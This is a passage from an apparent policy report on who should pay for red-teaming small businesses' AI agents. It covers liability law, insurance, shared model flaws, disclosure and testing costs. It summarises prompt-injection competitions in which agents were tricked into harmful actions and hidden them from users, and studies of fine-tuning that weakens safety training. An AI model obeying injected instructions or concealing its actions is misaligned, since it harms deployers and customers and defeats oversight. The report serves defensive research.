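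Nearly all the high-risk duties have yet to take effect. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

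Data-protection law applies to the bicycle shop sooner. Since 2018, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation has required firms that handle personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk and, where appropriate, to test their security measures regularly. If poor security exposes a customer's address, Article 82 lets the customer claim compensation from the shop, and sometimes from a supplier that handled the data on the shop's behalf. Neither article mentions red-teaming, but a careful shop would test an agent that has access to every order.

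The revised Product Liability Directive goes further towards making providers pay. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective component makes a product harmful, the injured person can claim from the maker of either. Suppose an electric bike uses an AI model to control its battery, and a flaw in the model causes a house fire. The homeowner could sue the bike's manufacturer, the model's provider or both. The provider would still be liable even if a contract said otherwise or a criminal had exploited the flaw. If technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

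The Directive would do much less about the refund agent. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to private property and lost or corrupted private data. It doesn't cover a business's lost refunds, purely financial losses or a breach of privacy. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the product, including any defects that volunteers introduced. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that might have filled some of these gaps, but withdrew it in 2025.

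The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. From 11 December 2027, they will also have to test their products' security regularly and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, usually at least five years. A vendor that sells help-desk software for shops to install would have these duties, but the bicycle shop would not, because it only runs an agent on its own website.

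### American law and bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal duty to red-team AI. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A flaw that caused heavy losses at every bicycle shop in California might still fall below that threshold.

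Other state laws are more relevant to ordinary harm. California's AB 316, also in force since January, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Utah has barred a similar excuse in consumer-protection cases since 2024. These laws prevent both the shop and the provider from blaming the software, but they don't decide which of them is at fault.

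The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as SB 53, rewards testing directly. It bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, but a company can defend itself by showing that it discovered the violation through its own testing. The Act names red-teaming as an example. A similar defence could be useful elsewhere, since a firm might otherwise avoid tests for fear of creating evidence against itself. But the Act bans such a narrow range of conduct that the defence gives a bicycle shop little reason to test for refund fraud.

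The "economic loss rule", which most states follow in some form, also makes it hard for a shop to recover its own losses. A business that has lost only money usually can't sue a product's maker for negligence, so it has to rely on its contract, which caps what it can recover.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act where private lawsuits fail, because federal law lets it pursue unfair or deceptive practices. An appeals court confirmed that this power covers careless data security in *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a case against a hotel chain that hackers had breached three times. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC could similarly accuse a shop that falsely advertises its agent as tested. A shop that makes no claims is safer, although careless security could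 still count as unfair. The agency can pursue only a few cases a year, so a firm of twelve people is an unlikely target either way.

Congress may change who pays. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If it became law in that form, a shopper whose address leaked might be able to claim from the model's developer, but the shop might not, because it is the developer's customer and so perhaps not a third party. Liability would also depend on whether "unintended" covers an action that a criminal tricked the model into taking. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has proposed a separate draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

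Other proposals focus on much larger dangers. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks about a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. Depending on the draft's wording, the override could remove some state rules on ordinary harm without replacing them.

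Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the largest developers. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results". This would stop a developer from withholding the fee after a bad result, but an evaluator might still go easy on a developer in order to be hired again.

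### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a deployer's chatbot came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the website, didn't allow refunds after travel, so Air Canada refused to pay.

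In February 2024, the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* rejected what it described as the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

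The bicycle shop could expect similar treatment if its agent promised a refund that its policy didn't allow. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, the sum was tiny, and the problem was an ordinary mistake, not an attack. The tribunal also had no reason to consider the company behind the chatbot's software, because Moffatt sued only the airline.

Some later cases have reached further up the supply chain. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a job applicant could pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screened applicants for many employers, because Workday might be acting as the employers' legal agent. Workday is closer to the help-desk vendor than to a foundation-model provider, but the ruling shows that the firm using a tool may not be the only one liable for it.

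*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to holding providers liable. After a 14-year-old died by suicide, his mother sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had talked to for months, and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed, including the claim that Google had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the product was defective or whether Google was liable.

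That same May, a Georgia judge dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because it warned users about errors and the journalist hadn't believed the statement. Warnings may protect a provider less well when an agent acts without anyone reading its output first. None of these three cases involved a criminal attacking a small firm's agent, so the bicycle shop can't learn much from them about who would pay after such an attack.

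### How an insurer could pay for a test

Insurance can turn an uncertain future loss into a bill that a small firm sees every year. In the earlier invented example, a $5,000 test would save the shop $3,000 and its customers $4,000. If the law made the shop compensate its customers and an insurer covered both losses, the insurer would expect to pay $7,000 in claims without the test. It could offer a $6,000 discount to a shop that bought the test, and the shop and the insurer would each come out $1,000 ahead.

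Insurers have paid for prevention before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. After ransomware claims soared around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require multi-factor authentication.

A refund agent is harder to inspect than a login page. An insurer that collects $800 a year from a bicycle shop can't spend $5,000 examining it, so it sends a questionnaire and perhaps scans the shop's public internet addresses. The scan might find an AI tool left open to strangers but wouldn't reveal the refund limit. An insurer that paid for a full test might also lose the customer to a cheaper rival the following year. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021) found that cyber insurance had improved security less than its supporters had hoped.

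### Exclusions, AI policies and AIUC-1

Many policies don't mention AI, which leaves the shop and its insurer to argue over coverage after a loss. Some crime policies, for instance, cover payments that a fraudster tricks an employee into making. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the shop would need to check whether its policy also covers payments that a fraudster tricks the agent into making.

Some insurers are excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general-liability policies. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans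 to use its exclusions. Losing AI cover gives a firm more reason to test but makes its customers less likely to be compensated.

Other companies sell AI cover explicitly. Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording in 2024 to confirm that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. Armilla, which sells AI policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, requires an assessment of a system before covering it and uses the results to set the policy's terms. The policy can pay out if the system later performs much worse than the assessment suggested.

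The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, has built its business around AIUC-1, a standard that covers AI agents' security, safety, reliability, data handling and related matters. To keep a certificate, a company needs independent adversarial testing at least every quarter, and the results help set the price of that company's insurance. An insurer that certifies bad products will pay more claims, so it has a stronger reason to demand serious tests than a certifier that only collects fees. However, AIUC profits from selling both the policies and the standard behind them.

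Its early customers were businesses that sell agents, such as the voice-agent company ElevenLabs. Quarterly tests would be far too expensive for one bicycle shop. The help-desk vendor could more easily afford certification, but the certificate wouldn't cover whatever each shop added to the agent.

### One flaw and thousands of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because an insurer with many customers can then predict its total claims. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance of losing $20,000 in a year (invented figures again). The insurer expects 100 claims, costing $2 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will almost always fall between 70 and 130. A premium of $300 per shop raises $3 million, enough to cover the claims in nearly any year.

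Now suppose all 10,000 shops use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that criminals find a flaw affecting every shop. The expected cost is still $2 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owe $200 million, or 67 years of premiums, in the remaining one. To be sure of paying, it would need access to another $197 million. If investors charged 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cost would be $9.85 million a year, and the premium would rise from $300 to almost $1,300.

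The insurer could instead cap its total payout or exclude events that hit many customers at once. Both choices keep premiums low by leaving shops without full cover in the year they most need it. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, can take some of the risk, but the same flaw may hit customers in every country and industry. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not an agent's error that caused 10,000 losses at once.

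In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which gave insurers some idea of the problem. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10% to 20%. Musser (2025) notes that it came amid renewed interest in federal legislation to make software developers liable. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but a flaw that criminals exploited quietly could go unnoticed for much longer.

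Correlated losses give insurers a reason to pay for tests of shared components. If a $200,000 test and the resulting repair halved the chance of the $200 million disaster, the insurer would save $1 million a year in expected claims. But rival insurers could benefit from the test without paying for it, and the insurer would still need the provider to make the repair. The insurer could put some pressure on the provider by charging shops more if they used a model that performed badly. It would have less success in court, because although an insurer that pays a claim can usually sue whoever was at fault, it has only the rights its customer had, and the shop had already agreed to the provider's liability cap.

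The table lists who must test and who pays for harm under the main rules and proposals as of early December 2026. Fines and penalties go to governments, so they don't compensate the people harmed.

| Regime | Who must test | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | The model's provider, for large-scale dangers | The Act sets fines but no compensation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's provider, including a firm that gives an existing system a high-risk purpose | The Act sets fines but no compensation |
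| EU data-protection law | Firms that handle personal data, in proportion to the risk | Usually the deployer, sometimes its suppliers |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Nobody directly | Makers of the product and of the defective component, for injury, private property and private data |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, from 11 December 2027 | The Act sets fines but no compensation |
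| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks | The law sets penalties but no compensation |
| Texas AI law | Nobody, although red-teaming can support a defence | The law sets penalties but no compensation |
| US consumer-protection law | Nobody by name, but firms need reasonable security and evidence for their claims | The firm that acted unfairly or deceptively |
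| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Nobody directly, but the deployer must take reasonable care | The deployer |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies | The developer, for unintended actions against third parties |
| Private insurance | Whoever the policy requires, if anyone | The insurer up to its limit, then whoever is liable |

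## How many flaws are shared, and whether a finding protects everyone exposed

Insurers worry about flaws that could hit 10,000 shops at once, but these may also be the cheapest to remove, because one repair can protect every shop. The case for charging the provider or a common fund gets stronger as shared flaws cause a larger share of the losses. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 shops together lose $2 million a year, and that a $500,000 testing programme at the provider would halve the losses from flaws in the shared model. If those flaws cause 80% of the losses, the programme saves $800,000, which is more than it costs. If they cause 20%, it saves only $200,000, and the money might be better spent testing individual shops' agents.

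### One attack for many targets

Security experts had a similar argument about Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance had created a monoculture, like a country that plants a single crop, and cited estimates that Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because the next computer was usually running Windows too. Spare computers are no protection if the same attack can reach them all, so the report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the installed computers in government or any critical industry. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the report, although it said that the experts had reached their conclusions independently.

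A monoculture also makes attacks more profitable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a criminal spends $10,000 devising an email that tricks one model, and each shop it fools yields $300. The criminal loses $9,700 if the email goes to a single shop. If it goes to 1,000 shops that use the model, the criminal makes a profit of $290,000 if it fools them all, and $20,000 if it fools one in ten. If the shops used ten different models, the criminal might have to spend the $10,000 ten times.

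*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) identifies a harm that requires neither an attacker nor a sudden shock. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, mistakes included. If both use it, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, that firm might have had a different favourite who was still available.

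They prove that however accurate two competing firms' evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever its rival does, even though the two firms together would make better hires if both kept their evaluators. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. It also assumes that a firm hiring second does better if its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind.

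Shops that buy the same AI model aren't competing for the same candidates, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Even for hiring, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated how large the loss can get in a related market and concluded that it doesn't seem to be a grave risk. But small deployers face a similar conflict between individual and collective interest. Each shop sensibly picks the model that is hardest to fool, and if they all pick the same one, they increase the reward for fooling it.

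### Attacks that carry over between models

The best evidence on shared flaws comes from public competitions that Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran with the UK's AI Security Institute and several large providers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. They made agents break their rules more than 62,000 times in about 1.8 million attempts, and every model failed at least once at every type of task. Attacks hidden in outside material, which is how a fraudster would reach the bicycle shop's agent, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

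The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per task, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of tasks, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the success rate approached 100% for most models. Models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

A follow-up contest measured this overlap in more detail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hide it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

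The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Of these, 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

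These figures probably exaggerate the danger from a typical criminal. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to trigger. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which inflates the overlap. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks. Still, such high transfer rates would be hard to explain if the models shared no flaws.

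The results support the case for charging providers but also reveal a problem with it. When the researchers tried the old attacks on Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new model can thus greatly reduce customers' exposure to known attacks, although criminals will look for new ones. But if an attack works on nine models, one provider's repair leaves the customers of the others exposed. Research into such attacks also helps a provider's competitors, which tempts each provider to free-ride. This is a reason for providers to fund the research jointly, as they already do on a modest scale through the competitions.

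Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, also mentions a new three-week bounty for prompt injections against "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in a real product. The bounty's results should be better evidence about deployed agents than results from simulated jobs.

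### Models that make the same mistakes

Models tend to make the same mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, whose questions had more answer options, the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

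Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More surprisingly, accurate models from different companies also agreed more often. A shop that switches providers to avoid a flaw may therefore gain less independence than it expects, especially if it moves between two of the best models.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to screen job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%.

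This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the competitions for deciding who should pay for red-teaming, because a wrong exam answer is not a security flaw. It matters more for how testers work. Many automated tests use one model to grade another, and Kim and colleagues found that such a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. A cheap test that relies on a single judge could therefore miss the failures that the judge shares.

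There is some evidence that models in the same family also have similar safety behaviour. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that how readily models refuse requests varies less within a family, even over several generations, than between families. Testing one model may therefore reveal something about others in its family, although refusing an offensive request is a different skill from ignoring a fraudster's email.

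### What fine-tuning changes

If the bicycle shop fine-tunes a model on its old emails, it creates a copy that the provider hasn't tested. The copy probably keeps many of the original's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models were significantly more vulnerable to attacks devised against their own base model than to attacks devised against unrelated models.

The copy may also lose some of the original's safety training, even when it is fine-tuned on harmless data. Williams and colleagues raised this concern, and later work supports it. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary material, such as medical or legal text, made models comply with requests they had previously refused. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites experiments in which just 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety.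 Filtering the training data for harmful content wouldn't help in these cases because the data contains none.

Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. Safety got worse in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe families but consistently improved in UltraMedical. The measured effect also depends on what researchers count as a failure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with dubious requests more often than they produced harmful answers. Researchers who count every answer as a failure will therefore report more danger than those who check whether the answers are harmful.

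Nobody knows how many deployers' copies have become less safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examined published fine-tuned versions of two small open-weight models, but it deliberately included some designed to be unsafe. Most of this research measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, but a refund agent is more likely to cause losses by obeying a stranger's instructions. Fine-tuning could affect one behaviour without affecting the other.

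Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to measure and repair the damage, because the damage is in that copy and not in the original. This supports charging the deployer. But Williams and colleagues warned that a shop that fine-tunes through a provider's service may be unable to repair its copy. The provider could run a standard safety check on every customer's copy and add the cost to the price of fine-tuning.

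### Which flaws are shared

Some of these flaws belong entirely to the provider or the deployer, but many need a contribution from both.

| Example | Kind of flaw | Who can reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A model reveals private information from its training data | Shared | The provider |
| A model obeys instructions in an email, and the agent can pay refunds | Shared, but harmful only with certain permissions | The provider, by making the model harder to fool, or the deployer, by limiting refunds |
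| A shop's fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training | Deployment-specific | The deployer, sometimes with the provider's help |
| An old returns policy promises refunds without proof of purchase | Deployment-specific | The deployer |

Nearly all the successful attacks that Dziemian and colleagues collected resemble the refund example. In 39 of their 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action, so an agent without the necessary tool would have passed even if its model was vulnerable to the attack. The high transfer rates therefore show that many models share a weakness, but not that the provider is always the least-cost avoider.

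The competitions also can't show how common deployment-specific flaws are, because the organisers wrote the agents' instructions and chose their tools. Testing every model under the same conditions is a good way to compare models, but it leaves out the mistakes that thousands of shop owners would make when setting up their own agents.

### How far a fix travels

Even when a flaw is shared, the fix may not reach everyone. Suppose a provider repairs a flaw that exposes 1,000 shops (invented figures). The 700 shops that use the current version of its hosted model get the repair automatically, but the other 300 do not. Of these, 150 have chosen to stay on an older version so that their agents don't suddenly behave differently, 50 use copies fine-tuned from that older version, and 100 run downloaded weights on their own computers. The provider may have no way to contact the last 100.

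Windows had the same problem. The Slammer worm struck in 2003, six months after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. Geer and colleagues described two groups who tended not to install patches: ordinary users, who often didn't understand them, and operators of critical systems, who feared a patch would break something. A small shop with an AI agent could leave it unpatched for both reasons.

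Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied what happens to downloaded models after they are flagged. They started with 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Most people would call the flaws ordinary software flaws, such as model files that can run hidden commands when a developer loads them. They found 3,757 of the flagged models named in the code of public projects, more than 5,000 projects in all. They also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones and more than 1,200 online applications that referred to them.

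One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 online applications, and other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it. When the researchers analysed how projects used flagged models, they found no recurring pattern of code that checked a model's origin or safety.

A mention in a project's code doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model, and some developers may have added it before the warning. But the study shows that a public warning can leave many possible victims, and that nobody has a list of them. Whoever pays to find a flaw in an open model may also have to pay to track down its users. A host that rents out open models could do this for its own customers, which is another reason to include hosts in any central payment.

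### Whom to tell about a flaw

A finding protects others only if the right people hear about it. Suppose a tester discovers that a certain kind of email fools the bicycle shop's agent. If the shop blocks such emails and tells nobody, it protects only itself. Publishing the trick before the provider has a fix would help criminals attack every other shop that uses the model. Researchers who find software flaws usually tell the maker first and publish once a patch is ready. That works less well for AI models, because retraining may only make a trick less reliable. Also, in the invented example above, 300 shops would still be waiting for the repair on the day of publication.

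At an October 2024 workshop, described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini raised the case of a flaw in a model that many companies reach through the same service. The flaw affects the developer and every deployer, and Carlini said there was no settled rule about which of them a researcher should inform. The provider would probably have to pass on the warning, since it may be the only one with a full list of customers.

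As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating provider the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the complete set to the British and American government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This protects customers of closed models well, but it protects small firms running Qwen less well, since anyone can now read those attacks and no provider can repair a firm's downloaded copy. Those firms can at least test their agents with the published attacks, and the researchers offer to run the full set on request.

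Researchers may also keep quiet because they fear the provider's response. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe providers suspending researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers then shared their findings only with close contacts or chose less sensitive topics. The paper asks providers to offer a legal safe harbour, in which they promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. It also asks for a technical safe harbour to protect researchers' accounts, either by letting universities or non-profits vouch for them or by offering a transparent appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support.

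Legal protection was most needed for tests of a model's behaviour. The US Justice Department had said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that AI safety research lacked the encouragement that Congress gives to security research. A fraudster who talks an AI agent into a refund hasn't necessarily broken into anything, so a researcher's imitation of that fraud might not count as security research.

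*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, broader reporting programmes at the providers, and a shared system to send each report to everyone the flaw might affect. Of these, the shared system would matter most to the long tail, because a flaw found in one shop's agent could then lead to a warning for the others. A common fund could reasonably pay for it.

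AI companies have only partly adopted flaw-reporting policies and protections for researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws specifically, but about two-thirds of those offered researchers some form of safe harbour. Among policies that took a position, 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection, while only 3 of 11 accepted jailbreaks. The study left out businesses that only add a chatbot to their websites, which are even less likely to have a reporting policy.

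In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers, exempts them from some of its terms of service, and supports them if someone else brings a claim. CyberScoop reported that it is meant to give AI research the kind of protection the Justice Department's policy gave security research. But it covers only systems the adopting company owns or controls. If the bicycle shop adopted it, a researcher could test the shop's agent without fear of being sued by the shop, but the model's provider could still suspend the researcher's account. Protection for the long tail therefore depends on providers and vendors adopting it too.

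### What incident databases can show

Nobody knows what share of real losses comes from shared flaws rather than deployment-specific ones, though that would be the most useful figure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from journalists, researchers and users, contained 1,130 incidents by the end of 2024. Piao and colleagues linked 320 of them to companies in their study and found that most involved harmful content, while the companies' policies dealt mainly with technical flaws. They did not sort the incidents by whether the flaw was shared, and news reports rarely contain enough detail to do so.

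The database also misses small businesses' losses, which matter most here. A journalist might write about an airline's chatbot but probably not about a bicycle shop that lost $200. The shop may not even know it was attacked, since the competition showed that an agent can be tricked into doing harm and then give its user a normal-looking reply. The reports manufacturers must now file under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act should improve records of flaws in commercial software, but not of a shop's mistakes in setting up its own agent.

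So far there are only rough impressions of how many flaws are shared. Lauren McIlvenny, who helps lead an AI security response team at Carnegie Mellon University, told the 2024 workshop that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. That suggests ordinary software errors are common, but not how many are shared, because such an error can be in a connector that thousands of firms use or in code a freelancer wrote for a single client.

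Investigators could do better by recreating incidents. For each one, they would need the model's version, the agent's instructions and permissions, and the text that caused the harm. They could first try that text on the model in a plain test setup and, with permission, on other firms' agents. If it worked widely, the flaw would be shared. They could then lower the refund limit or add an approval step and see whether the loss disappeared. Many incidents would have two possible remedies, so investigators should record the cost of each and the size of the loss. A few hundred cases, drawn from insurers' claims and payment companies' fraud records instead of the news, would give a much better idea of whether shared flaws cause closer to 80% or 20% of small firms' losses.

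## What testing one small deployment costs and what it finds

Someone would have to find deployment-specific flaws one shop at a time, whatever share of losses they cause. Who pays for that matters a great deal if it costs $5,000 a shop, but at $50 most shops could pay for it themselves, and the argument would mainly be about who tests the models.

The price of a test depends on which parts of the job it includes, and an advertised price may include only one or two. To test the bicycle shop's agent, someone first has to set up a safe copy, with made-up customers and a payment account that moves no real money. Attacking that copy mostly takes computing time. Someone then has to read the results and decide which ones matter, since a $60 refund to an angry customer could be fraud or good service. The problems that matter then need to be fixed. The shop also needs to repeat the attacks whenever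 it changes its returns policy, its vendor updates a connector or the provider replaces the model.

### What sellers charge

Human testers often charge by the day. On the UK government's online marketplace, Razorthorn's *AI Red Teaming* lists £950 to £1,250 a day, and Faculty lists £700 to £3,000 for a broader AI safety service that includes red-teaming. *G Cloud 14* (2026), a rate card on the same marketplace that doesn't name its supplier, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day, a third more than conventional penetration testing. These are list prices, and they don't show how many days it would take to test a small agent. Three days at £950 to £1,600 a day would cost £2,850 to £4,800, so the $5,000 test in the earlier invented example is realistic.

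Conventional tests of whole companies cost more. In *How Much Does a Pentest Cost?*, the security company Synack puts penetration tests at $5,000 and up, with an average of $18,300. Another vendor, TrustedSec, quotes $40,000 to $80,000 for a full red-team assessment of a firm with 100 to 1,000 employees, though a twelve-person shop would need far less.

Subscriptions are cheaper. Astra Security's *AI Pentesting That Catches Prompt Injections and Data Leaks* advertises automated checks with expert validation from $1,999 a year. *AI Pentesting*, a page by another vendor, CodeAnt AI, gives Astra's expert plan a list price of $5,999 and describes that price as a starting point for negotiation. Many sellers publish no price. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares six commercial platforms and finds prices for only one, Enkrypt AI, which charges $149 or $1,499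 a month for its two standard paid plans. The shop's owner would have to contact the other five companies' sales teams to learn their prices.

AWS charges $50 per "task-hour" for automated penetration tests, counting simultaneous tasks separately. In its example, a routine monthly test of an online shop takes 24 task-hours and costs $1,200. The first three rechecks of each finding are free, and new customers get a two-month trial that would easily cover a test of that size. But this is conventional penetration testing, which wouldn't check how the bicycle shop's agent handles refunds.

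### Running the test in-house

The Agent Security Index comparison also lists ten open-source tools, which are free to download. In its *AI Security Testing Costs Overview*, the software consultancy Netguru describes testing its own sales agent with one of them, Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March. Netguru estimated the cost of a full run for nine sets of tests, each based on a published security standard or law, at between $273 and $1,239 per set. With fewer attacks of each type, five of these sets cost between $61 and $127 and took about half an hour or less. Netguru warns that the smaller runs give less confidence and need more manual review.

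These figures are a vendor's estimates, not actual bills. They assume that each attempt uses 5,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure text, and that a million tokens cost $10. The software itself might add no cost. Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* lists 10,000 free attempts a month, enough for three of Netguru's largest reduced runs but not for one full run of 12,600.

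Netguru already had a working test environment and engineers who could write the code connecting Promptfoo to its agent. The bicycle shop has neither, so it would probably pay a freelancer more for the setup than for the attacks.

### What four automated services found

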